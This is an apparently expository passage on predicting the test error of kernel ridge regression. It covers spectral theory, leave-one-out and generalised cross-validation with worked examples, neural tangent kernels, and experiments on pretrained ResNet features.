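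For example, a Gaussian kernel of width 4 has coefficients c_ℓ that shrink by a factor of 16 with each degree. If v₁ = 4 and v₂ = 1, the eigenvalues relative to c₀ are 1/4 for z₁, 1/16 for z₂, 1/16 for the quadratic polynomial in z₁ and 1/64 for z₁z₂. Learning a quadratic function of the first component with this kernel therefore takes about as many samples as learning a linear function of the second.

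Karkada and colleagues prove that the third step is correct for Gaussian inputs when the kernel is very wide. Real images are only approximately Gaussian, so the Hermite polynomials are slightly correlated and a simple estimate would count some of the target's power twice. To avoid this, they remove the overlaps one polynomial at a time, starting from the lowest degree. Their experiments used 80,000 labelled images and 30,000 polynomials.

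The images came from CIFAR-5m (over five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Some targets were single polynomials of the image components. Others separated real classes, such as vehicles from animals or even digits from odd ones. The ridge was close to zero, and each trial used 5,000 new test images. The predicted curves stayed close to the measured ones for Gaussian, Laplace and neural tangent kernels. For the polynomial targets, the method also predicted how many samples would reduce the squared error to 0.5, including the constant factor. A model that gave all image directions the same variance produced badly wrong curves.

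The agreement depends on image preprocessing. For the Laplace and neural tangent kernels, Karkada and colleagues partly equalised the variances v_j of the image components and scaled all images to the same length. Without the scaling, the predictions for the Laplace kernel on real labels were poor. Their rule of thumb for this kernel is that (Σv_j)²/Σv_j² should be at least 20. This is the effective rank R₀ of Bartlett and colleagues, applied to the images instead of the kernel features, and it is only about 9 for unprocessed CIFAR-5m. The approximation also fails for narrow kernels, and for simpler datasets such as MNIST and tables of categories, because the components of these datasets are less Gaussian than those of complex photographs.

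This approach is closer to a theory of learning from data than diagonalising a kernel matrix is, because it shows which functions of the image a kernel learns first. It still needs 80,000 labels to predict the error of regressions trained on fewer, but the same set of target coefficients can be used for every rotation-invariant kernel.

### Estimating the error from the training set alone

Someone who wants only the error, and not an explanation of it, can estimate it from the n training samples. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one sample, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing response, and repeats this for every sample. For ridge regression, a shortcut makes the n refits unnecessary. Let G be the n × n matrix XXᵀ, or the kernel matrix, and let Q = (G + nλI)⁻¹. The prediction error for sample i when the fit omits it is exactly

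(Qy)_i / Q_ii,

provided that nλ stays the same when the sample is removed. The leave-one-out estimate is the average of the squares. At λ = 0, Q is simply G⁻¹, so the shortcut also works for an interpolator, whose training error is zero.

For example, two samples with features (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and responses 3 and 1 give a G with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so G⁻¹ has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. G⁻¹y is then (5/3, −1/3), and dividing by the diagonal entry 2/3 gives leave-one-out errors of 2.5 and −0.5. Fitting the second sample alone confirms the first error, since the minimum-norm fit is (0, 0.5, 0.5), which predicts 0.5 for the first sample instead of 3. The leave-one-out estimate is the mean of the squared errors, (6.25 + 0.25)/2 = 3.25. With a ridge of nλ = 1, the same steps give 3.56.

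Hastie and colleagues prove that, in their proportional limit, choosing the ridge penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation gives the same error as the best ridge penalty. An analyst therefore doesn't need to know the spectrum, the target or the noise level to tune the penalty well. Hastie and colleagues expect the same to hold for choosing when to stop gradient descent, but did not prove it.

Cross-validation that holds out larger groups of samples can give misleading error estimates near the double-descent peak. With 160 isotropic features, 200 samples, r² = 5, σ² = 1 and no ridge penalty, the excess risk is 4. Four-fold cross-validation fits each model to only 150 samples, which raises the excess risk to 15.3.

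Generalised cross-validation (GCV), which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978, replaces each Q_ii in the shortcut by their average:

GCV = (1/n)‖Qy‖² / ((1/n) Tr Q)².

In the two-sample example, both diagonal entries are equal, so GCV also gives 3.25. For a positive ridge, an equivalent form is the training error divided by the square of

(1/n) Σ λ/(λ + ŝ_i),

where ŝ₁, …, ŝ_n are the eigenvalues of G/n. Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, arrived at the same expression from the theory of random matrices. They show that Tr Q is close to 1/λ_*, so the average above is close to λ/λ_*. The common formula gives the training error as (λ/λ_*)² times the total error on new noisy responses. Dividing by (λ/λ_*)² therefore recovers the total error, and the target and the noise level drop out of the calculation.

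The earlier example had 100 samples, ten directions of variance 1, 10,000 directions of variance 0.001, a target of norm 1 in the strong directions and σ² = 1. With a ridge of λ = 0.05, the effective ridge λ_* is 0.163, and the formula predicts a training error of 0.10 and a total test error of 1.11. The training error is less than a tenth of the test error, but dividing it by (λ/λ_*)², which is 0.094, recovers the test error.

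Jacot and colleagues compared the estimate with measured error on 2,000 images of sevens and nines from MNIST and 1,000 particle collisions from a Higgs boson dataset. The estimates followed the measured error closely across three kernels and many widths and ridges. With only 200 images, the estimate and four-fold cross-validation both selected the best width and ridge, whereas a common likelihood criterion selected ridges that were too large. Their proof treats the features as Gaussian, and its error bounds grow without limit as the ridge goes to zero.

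*On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR* (Liu, Fokoue and colleagues, 2026) objects that training error has little power to predict test error, because a kernel matrix of full rank can fit any labels almost perfectly. That is true of training error alone, but GCV divides it by a term that goes to zero at the same rate as λ shrinks, so the ratio still depends on the labels. If y lies along one eigenvector of G with eigenvalue d, the estimate at λ = 0 is proportional to 1/d². It is therefore large for labels along the last eigenvectors, where d is smallest and where Liu and colleagues measure the largest test errors.

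GCV has a different weakness in that it relies on the entries Q_ii being similar. Leave-one-out does not, and on average it gives the correct error for n − 1 samples, whatever the distribution of the features. For the Laplace kernel with one-dimensional inputs and no ridge, fitting noise gives a total error of 5σ²/3, and leave-one-out converges to this value. But Q_ii is very large when two training inputs nearly coincide, and a few such pairs dominate ‖Qy‖². GCV therefore grows roughly as n/(ln n)², although the true error does not grow.

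### When a wide network is a kernel

Canatar and colleagues can apply a theory of kernels to neural networks because the weights of very wide networks hardly change during training. Suppose a network has m hidden units and its output is 1/√m times the sum of a_jφ(w_jᵀx). If every a_j shifts by a small amount δ in the direction that increases the output, each unit contributes about δ/√m, and the output changes by about δ√m. A shift of 1/√m in each a_j, or about 0.0045 when m = 50,000, is therefore enough to change the output by about 1.

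With such small changes, the output is nearly linear in them:

f(x; θ₀ + b) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀb,

where θ₀ stands for the initial weights, b for their changes and ∇f for the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. These derivatives act as fixed features. Gradient descent starts from b = 0, so it finds the minimum-norm interpolator, and the trained network matches ridgeless regression with the neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ∇f(x′; θ₀), as long as its initial output is close to zero. Hastie and colleagues point out that applying their own formula requires a further step, Gaussian universality.

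Canatar and colleagues tested the correspondence on a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units, using 25-dimensional inputs and a linear target with various amounts of label noise. The formula, kernel regression and the trained network agreed closely up to a certain sample size, but with more samples the network's error differed from that of kernel regression. Canatar and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's finite width, because at finite width the random initial weights add noticeably to the error.

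The random-feature formula of Simon and colleagues gives an idea of how large this effect might be. The extra error from finite width contains the factor n/(p − n), which for p = 50,000 is 1% at 500 samples and 11% at 5,000. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that only the last layer learns, and both layers learned in the experiment.

### Features from pretrained networks

Networks used in practice have finite width and are trained. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) ran kernel regression using the derivatives ∇f of real image-recognition networks as features. The networks were ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, some with random weights and others trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, regression on these features misclassified 19.0% of the test images, compared with 15.9% after further training of the whole network and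 33.9% for a linear model on its last layer alone. Kernel regression can therefore come fairly close to the accuracy of the network itself.

Wei and colleagues then compared GCV with the measured error for many sample sizes and ridges. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the measured error, in both absolute and relative terms. The largest discrepancies occurred when nλ was small. They also tried two simpler predictors. One used only the length of the fitted coefficient vector divided by √n, as many older bounds do. The other used only the spectrum, with a signal strength and a noise level chosen afterwards to match the measured errors as well as possible. The correlations with the measured error were:

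| Dataset and network | GCV | Spectrum only | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The norm predicts the wrong direction. As n grows, the norm of the interpolator rises faster than √n, while its test error falls.

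Wei and colleagues found that pretraining spread the data over more directions, although it might be expected to help by concentrating the data in fewer. On CIFAR-10, the eigenvalues fell roughly as i^(−1.54) for the untrained ResNet-18 and more slowly, as i^(−1.27), for the pretrained one. Alignment with the target improved, with the squared coefficients β_i² growing as i^0.47 before pretraining and only as i^0.09 after it.

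From these exponents, the common formula predicts that the error under the best ridge falls as n^(−0.066) for the untrained features and n^(−0.181) for the pretrained ones. The measured exponents were −0.059 and −0.162. At the measured rates, ten times more data reduces the error by 13% without pretraining and by 31% with it. The formula explains why the pretrained features are better, which GCV alone cannot do.

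Wei and colleagues also prove that GCV approaches the true error if a version of the Marchenko–Pastur law holds for the features. They assume nothing more about independence or p/n. But their bound on the gap between GCV and the true error is proportional to 1/(λ√n), so it grows as √n when λ is about 1/n, which is a natural size for the ridge. GCV works considerably better in the experiments than the proof guarantees.

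### Why the effective-rank bounds need a different test

The poor results for the spectrum-only predictor do not refute the bounds of Bartlett et al. That predictor comes from Dobriban and Wager, and it assumes a target with no preferred direction.

The effective ranks of a real kernel are fairly easy to estimate. The sum of all s_i is the average of K(x, x), the sum of all s_i² is the average of K(x, x′)² over pairs of different inputs, and a large kernel matrix gives the top eigenvalues to subtract. But the theorem is hard to test because its constants are unknown. If k*/n + n/R_{k*} equals 0.1 and noise adds 0.3σ² to the measured error, that neither confirms nor contradicts the theorem. An experiment can test only how the error due to noise changes with n or the effective ranks, and this requires adding noise of known variance.

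The noise already present in image labels is of little use for testing the formulas. Fewer than 1% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, and Wei and colleagues show that noise and signal can be impossible to tell apart. They add a feature √t · ξ to the inputs, where ξ is the label noise, and give it the coefficient 1/√t, so that the labels become an exact linear function of the features. As t shrinks to zero, the predictions of ridge regression on the enlarged inputs approach those on the original inputs. A noisy problem is therefore the limit of noiseless problems whose targets have ever larger norms.

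The 2019 bound on the bias does worse because it is proportional to ‖β‖². With clean labels, the interpolator is a projection of β, so its squared norm is at most ‖β‖². That squared norm grows faster than n in the measurements of Wei and colleagues, so the bound, which divides ‖β‖² by only √n, is useless here. The later bound of Tsigler and Bartlett avoids this problem by using the power of the target in the tail instead, but its constants are also unknown.

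### When the network learns its features

All three theories take the features as given. Hastie and colleagues say that learning the features could significantly change how an interpolator behaves, and Canatar and colleagues note the same limitation. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem does not cover neural networks. The gap between 19.0% and 15.9% on CIFAR-100 may partly reflect features that improve during further training, and no formula for a fixed kernel can predict that improvement.

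The kernel eigenvalues s_i still partly predict training time in networks that learn features. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks, scaled so that their features change during training, on single Hermite polynomials of Gaussian inputs and of CIFAR-5m images. They used fresh samples at each step and measured how long each network took to reduce its squared error to 0.1. Polynomials with larger eigenvalues took less time, as they would in kernel regression, but the training time grew only as 1/√s_i. Under gradient descent with a fixed kernel, the error in component i shrinks at a rate proportional to s_i, so the time grows as 1/s_i. A component with a hundredth of the eigenvalue therefore takes these networks about ten times as long to learn, instead of the hundred times expected with a fixed kernel.

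This experiment measured training time, not the number of samples needed, and each target was a single polynomial. It does not provide a replacement for the error formula.

Applying the formula to the features of a finished network does not solve the problem, because those features depend on the training labels. Suppose the 100 training labels are pure noise with variance 1, and training has changed the features so that G is T times the identity plus a multiple of yyᵀ, which raises the eigenvalue along y from T to 10T. At λ = 0, GCV and leave-one-out both give an error estimate of about 0.01. The true error on new noisy labels is at least 1, because no model can predict pure noise.

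Wei and colleagues avoided this problem because their features came from random weights or from ImageNet, not from the labels of the task they tested. When a network learns its features from the task itself, a valid estimate requires labelled data not used in training, and one can measure the network's error directly on that data.
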